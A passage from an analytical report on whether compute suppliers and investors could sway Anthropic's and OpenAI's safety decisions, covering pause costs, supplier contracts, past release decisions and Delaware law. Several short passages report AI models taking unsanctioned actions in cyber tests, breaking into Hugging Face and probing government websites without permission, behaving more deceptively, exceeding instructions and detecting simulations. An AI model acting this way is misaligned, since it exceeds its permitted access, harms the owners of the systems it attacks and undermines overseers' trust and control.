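Anthropic would still get some value from the idle chips, because it could use them for the purpose of the pause, which is to test the dangerous model more thoroughly or train a safer one. The table also leaves out any growth during the delay, although customers might buy more of the existing models.

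Paying for compute after the pause is the harder problem. From October 2027 the commitments average about $117 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic needs sales to rise by more than 70% just to cover compute, and it signed the contracts expecting that they would. If a delay in 2027 let a competitor take the best customers, it might not hurt Anthropic until 2028 or 2029, when the larger bills came due. So even if the bank balance could easily cover a six-month delay, directors who looked three years ahead might not think the company could easily afford one.

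Anthropic shows no sign of planning a long pause alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will slow frontier model development only if the rest of the industry does too. An industry-wide slowdown would cost Anthropic less than pausing alone because its customers would have no better models to switch to, though its minimum payments for compute would stay the same.

### Spreading the work

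Anthropic limits its dependence on any one supplier mainly by buying from several. It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that Anthropic wrote software to assign jobs to particular chips and clouds, which took "years of significant investment to build". The software keeps costs down and lets the company rely less on each supplier.

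Anthropic has not published what it costs to move work from one kind of chip to another, but most of the expense is engineers' time. Each maker's chips need their own low-level code, and a model that runs quickly on one may run slowly on another until engineers rewrite parts of it. They then have to check that the answers are still right. In September 2025 Anthropic described three faults that had made Claude's answers worse. One came from the compiler for Google's TPUs, the program that turns a model's code into instructions for the chip, so the quality of an answer could depend on which chips handled the request. A developer that uses four kinds of chips has to look for such faults on all of them, including when it tests whether a model is safe.

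Customers' requests are fairly easy to move between cloud companies because each one is small and finishes quickly. A training run is much harder to move because it needs a very large number of chips working together for weeks. If one cloud company became difficult to work with, Anthropic could probably keep serving customers, but its next model might be delayed by months.

The minimum payments weaken this defence too. Suppose Anthropic quarrels with Google and moves $500 million of work a month to Amazon. If that takes its spending with Google below the minimum, it still owes Google the $500 million, and it may also have to pay Amazon for the work unless it already has idle capacity there. Anthropic can threaten to place its next order elsewhere, but it has little leverage with Google over existing orders that run until 2033.

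Anthropic's importance as a customer also varies greatly between suppliers. By Cape Fear Advisors' estimates, a year of Anthropic's orders equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue and 39% of Broadcom's, so losing Anthropic would hurt both companies badly. The figure for each of the three big cloud companies is below 5%. Amazon has far more at stake as an investor than as a supplier. It valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic had promised to spend with it over ten years.

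Most of the $900 billion reflects how much compute Anthropic thinks it needs. Using many suppliers can add to the bill, because each wants a minimum payment before it builds anything and a developer that wants to be able to switch needs spare capacity. But a single supplier selling Anthropic the same amount would probably have asked for similar guarantees and charged more. Anthropic also bought some of its most expensive compute because it had too little. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which it said cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

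Anthropic's suppliers still share an interest in its growth, even though it has added more of them. Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom now own shares in Anthropic and sell it chips or capacity, as Amazon and Google do, so a delay could disappoint all six. Each could then become a little less generous about late payments or new orders, without needing to coordinate with the others.

### Anthropic's own data centres

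Anthropic is also trying to rely less on the cloud companies through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land, power and buildings, run the data centres, and lease the compute to Anthropic. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

The programme's timing is its best feature for a company that might want to slow down. Anthropic reserves the buildings and power early but waits to order the chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the prospectus, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. If the directors decided to train more slowly, they could order fewer chips for a building that was not yet full, but they could not reduce the minimum payments to Google and Amazon.

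The programme also replaces some suppliers with others. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). A new company created for the deal will own the chips, and deliveries will start in 2027. Broadcom has promised to support the chips' resale value up to the amount of the senior loans, so it bears much of the risk that they will be worth little when the lease ends.

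None of these lenders sells a competing model, which is an improvement on Google or Microsoft. But they have no interest in Anthropic's mission, and they depend on its rent. A long pause would probably raise the cost of borrowing the next $63 billion, even if Anthropic never missed a payment. Several of its smaller suppliers also rely on borrowed money, and Anthropic warns that if they can't get financing, they may deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

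### OpenAI's other suppliers

OpenAI has followed the same strategy on a similar scale, but less is known about its terms because it has not sold shares to the public. Its largest known contract apart from the Azure order is with Oracle. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute over roughly five years. That averages $5 billion a month, almost as much as all of Anthropic's commitments for the year to September 2027. Its orders from Amazon and Cerebras add another $158 billion.

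OpenAI's deal with AMD reverses the usual direction of investment by letting the developer take a stake in its supplier. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns these shares in stages as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price rises. At $200 a share, the full award would be worth $32 billion.

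This gives OpenAI a stake in a supplier's success and may help pay for the chips. It also gives OpenAI another reason to install them on schedule. Delaying a single release would not matter, since OpenAI could install the chips anyway and use them for something else. But slowing down training for a year might mean that OpenAI receives the shares later.

In some ways OpenAI is better protected than Anthropic against a hostile supplier. Oracle sells no frontier model of its own and depends on OpenAI for a large part of its expected growth, so it can hardly afford to drop OpenAI over a delayed release. But Oracle has also borrowed heavily to build the data centres, so it might be unable to accept lower payments from OpenAI during a pause, even if it wanted to.

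### Suppliers that sell rival models

Four of Anthropic's suppliers (Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX) sell rival models and can see what Anthropic orders. Google could infer from an unexpected drop in those orders that a new model was having problems, weeks before anyone announced a delay.

Google would probably lose more from such a delay as a shareholder in Anthropic than it would gain as a rival. At the offering price, its 13.4% stake was worth about $190 billion. If a six-month delay cost Anthropic the $10.9 billion of sales in the earlier example and lowered its share price by 5%, Google would lose about $9.5 billion on its shares. Its profit on the lost sales would almost certainly be smaller than that, even if Gemini won all of them. Google might decide differently if it came to believe that one company would win most of the market, because a six-month delay could then determine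 which company did.

SpaceX was not among the suppliers that bought Anthropic shares at the listing, and it trains its own Grok models at a site where it also rents chips to Anthropic. The prospectus for SpaceX's own share sale, quoted in Willison (2026), mentions both uses. SpaceX has less reason than Amazon or Google to object to a delay, because it would still collect its rent and might win customers for Grok.

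SpaceX has the clearest right to end its supply. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that it could give notice on one agreement in January 2027, ending that capacity by early April, and on the other in March, ending that capacity by the end of May. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that brought SpaceX $5.0 billion in the third quarter, more than a third of SpaceX's revenue. If so, SpaceX accounted for about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter, though for a smaller share of its capacity if SpaceX was supplying the costly short-term chips.

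SpaceX would be unlikely to give notice just to punish Anthropic, a competitor, for being careful, because it would lose a third of its revenue. It might still do so if it needed the chips for Grok or found a customer who would pay more. Most of Anthropic's conditional orders are for capacity it expects to pay for after September 2027, so they could not fill the gap in time. Anthropic's directors might then have to decide whether a new model was safe to release while the company was short of chips to serve its older ones.

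## What developers did when safety and revenue conflicted

Anthropic's accounts suggest it could afford to hold a model back for six months. It is easier to judge whether Anthropic or OpenAI would do so from what each has done when safety threatened its revenue. For each decision, it helps to ask what safety required, what it cost, whether a supplier acted, and whether the body responsible for the mission acted.

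### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and decided not to release it. The company wanted to test the model further and feared that a launch would start a race between developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Anthropic launched Claude the following March.

In 2022, when Anthropic had almost no sales to lose, it held Claude back and gave up the chance to launch the first widely used chatbot. In hindsight that chance was worth a great deal, though nobody knows whether Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did. Amazon and Google had not yet made their large investments and the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not exist, so the founders had no big supplier to please and no trustees to consult. The case is useful mainly as a baseline, because it shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to wait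 when no supplier owned a large part of the company.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards the company needed before it trained or released more capable models, and committed it to pause if they were not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause whether or not its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors carried on.

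The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes a version in force since July 2026, under which Anthropic may still pause development if it chooses to, as any company may. The old commitment could have helped a director persuade a reluctant chief executive to stop a training run, but the new wording would not.

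In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities. A week later, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a "script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Anthropic's models were not obviously better behaved than OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Still, Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, and the old policy might not have required a pause either.

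There is no public evidence that a supplier asked Anthropic to drop the promise. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round earlier that month, partly from Microsoft and Nvidia, so it was not waiting for their money. The policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, and the directors presumably did so. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board. Dropping the promise brought in no revenue, but it removed the risk that a rule written in 2023 would stop Anthropic from growing while its compute bills kept rising.

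### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic held back a product again in April 2026. Its new Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost as a result, and the company was growing so quickly that the loss was barely visible. According to AllMind's record of Anthropic's announcements, annualised revenue passed $30 billion by early April and $47 billion in May.

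Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were among the first partners in Glasswing. Anthropic's main suppliers could therefore use Mythos to protect their own systems while other customers waited, which gave them less reason to object to the limited release. It may also have suited Anthropic for reasons unrelated to safety, since the company was short of chips and serving a very large model to everyone is expensive.

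The trustees reportedly took part in the decision. They cannot order or forbid a release, so they could only have advised or persuaded the people who can.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's riskiest refusal was to a customer, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

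The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic then told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The order also records that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another AI company.

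On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The threats conflicted, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

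Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic's compute as well as its sales. Anthropic cannot train or run its models without rented computers, and its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the US military. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Having several suppliers would not have protected Anthropic, because they all wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

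The suppliers did not have to choose, because the formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei as saying that it applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of their military contracts. According to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*, Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Claude could remain available to every customer except the department. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon announced they would also keep offering Claude for nondefense work. Amazon helped its military customers move to other models on its own cloud.

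In this case, the suppliers acted in Anthropic's favour. The same financial interests that could make a supplier resent a delayed release gave them a reason to support the developer. But the narrower letter let all three keep both the military and Anthropic as customers, so they took little risk. Nobody knows what Amazon would do if it had to give up either its military contracts or Anthropic.

Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. The court suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled between mid-February and early April, so the refusal cost much less than the company had feared. It is still a fair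 test of Anthropic's independence, because it looked costly in February and Amodei could not have known how revenue would grow.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. A separate case about a designation under another law was still before an appeals court in Washington. Anthropic welcomed the ruling and said it remained focused on working with the government, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

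Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth on the company's behalf. Management took the costly position itself, so the trustees had no need to overrule it. The case is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will risk a lot of money for a principle, but weaker evidence about suppliers. Amazon and Google stood to lose much from the government's retaliation but little from the two restrictions themselves, whereas a six-month delay to a major model would hurt them directly.

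The refusal did not keep AI out of military systems either. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left room for broad military use.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

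In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for a new research effort over the next four years. The Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

In May 2024, Fortune cited people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who said the team had never received anything close to the 20% of compute OpenAI had pledged to it and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had struggled for compute while safety took a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after creating it.

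The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold over the four years, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the total by the end.

Safety research needed chips that OpenAI could otherwise have used for products. Microsoft supplied those chips and was short of them itself, which partly caused OpenAI's shortage. But OpenAI's managers decided which requests to refuse. There is no public sign that Microsoft asked them to put products first, or that the nonprofit's board tried to enforce the promise. Most of the reported refusals would have been small decisions about single requests, which a board would rarely hear about.

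### Astra and the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI did more when a safety rule applied to a particular model. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, which the company had never before done for safety reasons.

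OpenAI also had a more immediate reason for caution, because other models of its own had broken into Hugging Face. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

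OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. It had not announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue it gave up. OpenAI estimated that checking its models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced a similar system for customers' use of Astra, so part of the cost continued after the launch. A cloud supplier has little reason to oppose this kind of safety measure, because the developer has to rent more chips for it.

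Unlike the Superalignment team, the safety staff who ran the monitoring did not have to compete with product teams for each batch of chips, because OpenAI required the monitoring whenever its most capable models used tools in training and testing.

A few weeks later OpenAI gave up something more valuable when it again paused training of its most advanced models, after its AI agents had entered government websites without permission. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model, which in testing was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely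 to exceed its instructions.

OpenAI had planned to launch Astra 6.1 in October but cancelled it the day before its annual developer conference (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same underlying model, so it did not lose its whole investment. Even so, this is the clearest known case of either company withholding a nearly finished product that it badly wanted to sell.

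Neither episode shows that OpenAI's releases are safe. OpenAI had found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. But on the day OpenAI withdrew version 6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

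The role of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is also unclear. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee can overrule that decision. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September. The committee may not have needed to step in, since management had already slowed down.

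In November 2025 Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever had to halt or change a release. In May 2026 he testified that it had twice formally requested a delay, so both requests came before the Astra decisions. He did not name the models. His testimony is the only firm public evidence that the committee has used this power, and there is no public record of it cancelling a release outright.

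### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

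OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company promised a specific delay.

If a developer kept a model internal, a company that only rents out chips could still collect its rent if the developer used the model for research. Amazon and Google would lose the fees they earn from reselling the model, and their shares in the developer might be worth less. An internal model can still escape its test environment, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face, and outsiders would have fewer chances to examine it.

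Anthropic uses a stronger model than the ones it sells. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use "Model 2" heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release. A developer may therefore leave a model unreleased for reasons other than safety, such as expecting to have a better one soon.

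### Telling the causes apart

Only the Defense Department dispute forced suppliers to take a public position on a developer's safety policy.

| Decision | What safety required | What it cost | Known supplier action | Known action by the governing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | More testing before release | The chance to launch before ChatGPT | None; no large supplier stakes yet | The founders decided; the trust did not exist |
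| Commitment to pause, 2026 | Keeping the promise | A possible halt in the future | None | The board's approval was necessary for the change |
| Mythos, 2026 | Limited access | Unknown sales | Several suppliers got early access | The trustees reportedly had a part |
| Defense Department, 2026 | Two restrictions on use | Billions of dollars at risk, with a much smaller loss in the event | Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept offering Claude for other work | Management refused; the trustees had nobody to overrule |
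| 20% of compute, 2023–24 | Chips for alignment research | Fewer chips for products | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Stronger safeguards first | Slower research and extra compute | None | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Cancelling a release | The October launch | None | None |

People inside the companies mention competition more openly than any other cause. Kaplan used it to explain why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. These statements deserve some weight, but competition may not be the whole explanation. An executive can blame a competitor without offending anyone the company depends on, but would find it much harder to blame a supplier such as Amazon.

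Google and Meta provide a rough comparison because they own their compute and do not need an outside cloud company's approval. Jackson thinks they still have huge incentives to rush out new models despite safety concerns. If they release models as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic do, dependence on suppliers cannot be the main reason for haste. But neither Google nor Meta began with a promise to put safety ahead of profit, so a supplier might still be the reason a more cautious company ends up behaving like everyone else.

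Investors also want growth, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public during the summer of 2026. On 1 September OpenAI announced limits on access to Astra's hacking abilities, while Anthropic released new versions of its models after criticism that they cost too much and refused too many requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to reassure Wall Street and governments at the same time. Investor pressure is especially hard to separate from supplier pressure because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both investors and suppliers. As a shareholder, Amazon wants growth just as a pension fund does. It has influence as a supplier only when that influence depends on its control of compute, for example if Anthropic's directors fear losing their place in the queue for chips.

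The founders' beliefs best explain why Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 and why it resisted the Pentagon when giving in would have been easier. Anthropic told the court that abandoning its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But the founders also believe that a safety-minded company does more good if it stays among the leaders. Someone who believes this will want to release strong models and buy a lot of compute, which Amazon and Google would also like. Anthropic's rapid growth may therefore benefit its suppliers even if they did nothing to influence it.

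Governments have pushed developers both to loosen restrictions and to tighten them. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic switched them off for every customer until the government lifted the controls 18 days later. AllMind notes that Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives wanted clear rules instead of such case-by-case decisions.

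The government may also have influenced OpenAI's more cautious decisions. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the first Astra delay. The company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet the president. Its researchers' concerns are enough to explain the cancellation, but the meeting would have made those concerns more awkward to ignore.

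### Why silence is weak evidence

A supplier can influence a safety decision without doing anything that would appear in a lawsuit or a news story. Suppose an engineer wants three more months to test a model. Her manager knows that the company has committed to new data centres and needs revenue to pay for them, so he asks her to finish in three weeks. The directors approve a plan with a three-week test. Nobody at the supplier knows about the conversation, and the board minutes record no disagreement.

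The minutes would be the same even if three weeks had been enough. The engineer might have been too cautious, or the manager might have been worried about a competitor. The manager himself might not know which consideration mattered most.

The lack of a public record of suppliers influencing safety decisions is some evidence against crude threats, but almost none against self-censorship by developers. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that suppliers influence these decisions. If influence usually came through written threats, and these became public 80% of the time, finding no record would lower that probability to about 17%. If it usually came from developers quietly anticipating what suppliers wanted, and this became public only 5% of the time, finding no record would lower it to about 49%.

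The lack of recorded conflicts does not show that directors censored themselves or that suppliers leave developers alone. If every quiet year counts as proof that directors were too frightened to act, no record could contradict the claim of self-censorship. An email showing that an executive shortened a safety test because of a compute bill would be evidence of influence, and a director's sworn account of a costly delay that suppliers knew about and did not oppose would be evidence of independence.

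## Who outside the companies can enforce a safety mission

If worries about compute bills led Anthropic's directors to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid, the people who depend on that grid could not sue the directors for neglecting the company's mission. Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, lets only shareholders bring that kind of case, and the two companies' largest shareholders include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

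### What Delaware law requires of directors

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people affected and the public benefit, but does not specify how much weight each should get. Two directors could disagree about whether sales justify a 1% chance of a blackout, and both might meet the duty.

The statute also protects directors from second-guessing. They have done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who delayed a model for six months after reading a worrying test result would be safe from a shareholder who wanted the revenue. They would probably also be safe if they released the model despite the result, as long as a sensible person could have agreed with them. This freedom, which Anthropic's *The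 Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as "legal latitude", mainly helps a board that already wants to be cautious.

A board could lose the protection if it approved a launch without asking for the test results, because its decision would not be informed. It could also lose the protection if directors had a personal interest in the decision. Owning shares in one of the developer's suppliers might count as a conflict, although owning shares in the developer itself usually does not. Altman and D'Angelo, who sit on OpenAI's board and own shares in the chip company Cerebras, might have to let the other directors decide whether to cut OpenAI's orders from Cerebras.

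Even a successful lawsuit would rarely cost a director money. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for most mistakes, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under the statute, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A developer could write a stricter rule into its certificate, but it might then struggle to find good directors.

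In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about the state's companies, applied these rules to a change of control for the first time. Two of the largest lenders to MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, had gained control of it through a financing deal. Other shareholders sued the lenders and the directors who had reviewed the deal. The court dismissed the case because the shareholders had not alleged enough to overcome the directors' protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026).

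The court also held that these directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, who often must get the highest price when selling control, had no such duty. The ruling would help Anthropic's board refuse a generous takeover offer from a supplier. But it also suggests that if the company ran short of cash and the board gave control to a lender, shareholders would find it hard to undo the deal.

### Who can sue

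Shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%.

Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier for shareholders to sue. At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, so a 2% stake would have been about $28 billion. Shareholders now need $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares, which a thousand people could meet together with $2,000 each. If they sued on the company's behalf, they would generally need to have owned their shares when the directors made the decision being challenged. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its shareholders still need 2%, which was $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation.

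The threshold for suing depends on the number of shares held, so Amazon and Google qualify at Anthropic even though their stock carries no general vote. Microsoft qualifies at OpenAI. Any of them could argue that a delayed release neglected shareholders' financial interests. The supplier would very likely lose, but the case could take up the directors' time and bring out embarrassing documents. A supplier could also sue a board for being reckless, but it has little reason to if it gains from the developer's growth.

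Suppliers would have a much stronger case if a developer broke a contract. If Anthropic stopped making its minimum payments to Google during a safety pause, Google could sue for the money. The directors' duty to balance other interests would not excuse the breach.

People who own no shares cannot enforce the balancing duty. Someone harmed by a model can bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence, but only after the harm has happened. Investors can sue if Anthropic misled them about its safety practices, which gives the company a reason to describe those practices honestly, and perhaps to promise less.

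Outsiders have no general right to see how the company is doing. The statute requires it to report on the public benefit at least once every two years, but only to shareholders, and an outside audit is optional. Anthropic goes further than the statute requires by publishing a report every year. In the 2026 report, its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work".

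### Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's attorneys general

Anthropic and long-standing groups of shareholders can go to court if the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust neglect their duties. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the ownership test was based on equity, so Amazon and Google might qualify even though they have no general vote. Anthropic may have changed the terms before it filed the agreement in October 2026.

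This arrangement is awkward because the trust is meant to restrain the company and its shareholders. They would have much more reason to sue trustees for being too strict than for doing nothing.

Under a separate agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. A trustee who heard a rumour about a dangerous model could ask for the test results, for example. Anthropic can refuse some requests, for instance to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. If it refused, the trustees could try to enforce the agreement or replace the directors they had elected. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

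State attorneys general probably have less power over Anthropic than over OpenAI. They supervise charities, and Anthropic's trust has a purpose but is not set up as a charity. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California can investigate it, demand documents and ask a court to remove directors who misuse its assets. They also set conditions for OpenAI's restructuring, including nonprofit control and a duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. If OpenAI broke a condition, either office could ask a court to enforce it.

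The attorneys general do not need to own shares or show that a decision harmed them personally. But both are elected officials with many other duties, and neither office specialises in testing AI models. They would probably notice if OpenAI sold the shares that let the Foundation appoint the board, but would find it much harder to notice if a manager cut a safety test from three months to three weeks. They also have no authority to make Microsoft deliver chips to a developer that slows down.

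### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission by suing the company. He had donated about $44 million between 2015 and 2017, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He argued that OpenAI had misused the money by becoming a for-profit business, and told jurors "it's not OK to steal a charity" (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping with the breach.

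Musk asked the court to undo the October 2025 restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up their gains. The Next Web reports that he sought up to $134 billion, Michigan Public (2026) up to $150 billion, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, up to $180 billion. The money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce". Another OpenAI lawyer, William Savitt, said Musk had sued only after founding a competing AI company. Musk could have been right about OpenAI and still have wanted to damage a competitor. When enforcement depends on private lawsuits, the people with enough money and motivation to sue may have interests of their own.

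The trial evidence showed that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI through its approval rights and its comments on board candidates, but influence alone would not have made Microsoft liable. Musk had to show that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that Microsoft had knowingly and substantially helped with the breach. An investor that pressed for revenue and received it might have weakened the mission without being liable under that test.

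On 18 May 2026, after a trial of about three weeks, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, because he had known about the actions he complained of for more than three years before filing. The verdict was only advisory, according to Law360, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once, saying there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

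Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". To revive his claims on appeal, he would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late before a court could consider whether OpenAI or Microsoft had done anything wrong.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a mission weakens gradually. A donor may have too little evidence to sue after the first doubtful deal, but may miss the deadline by waiting for more. California's attorney general generally has ten years to bring a case over charitable assets, which is another reason public officials are better placed than donors to enforce OpenAI's mission.

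### What competition law can reach

Competition authorities can act against suppliers directly. American law lets them challenge some exclusive contracts and any share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. The FTC used its powers to study suppliers' deals with developers, and the UK's competition regulator examined Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, but neither ordered a supplier to give anything up.

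In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in a US Justice Department case that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November, the department proposed that the court make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, which would have included its shares in Anthropic. The department was concerned that Google might use such investments to control products that could compete with its search engine.

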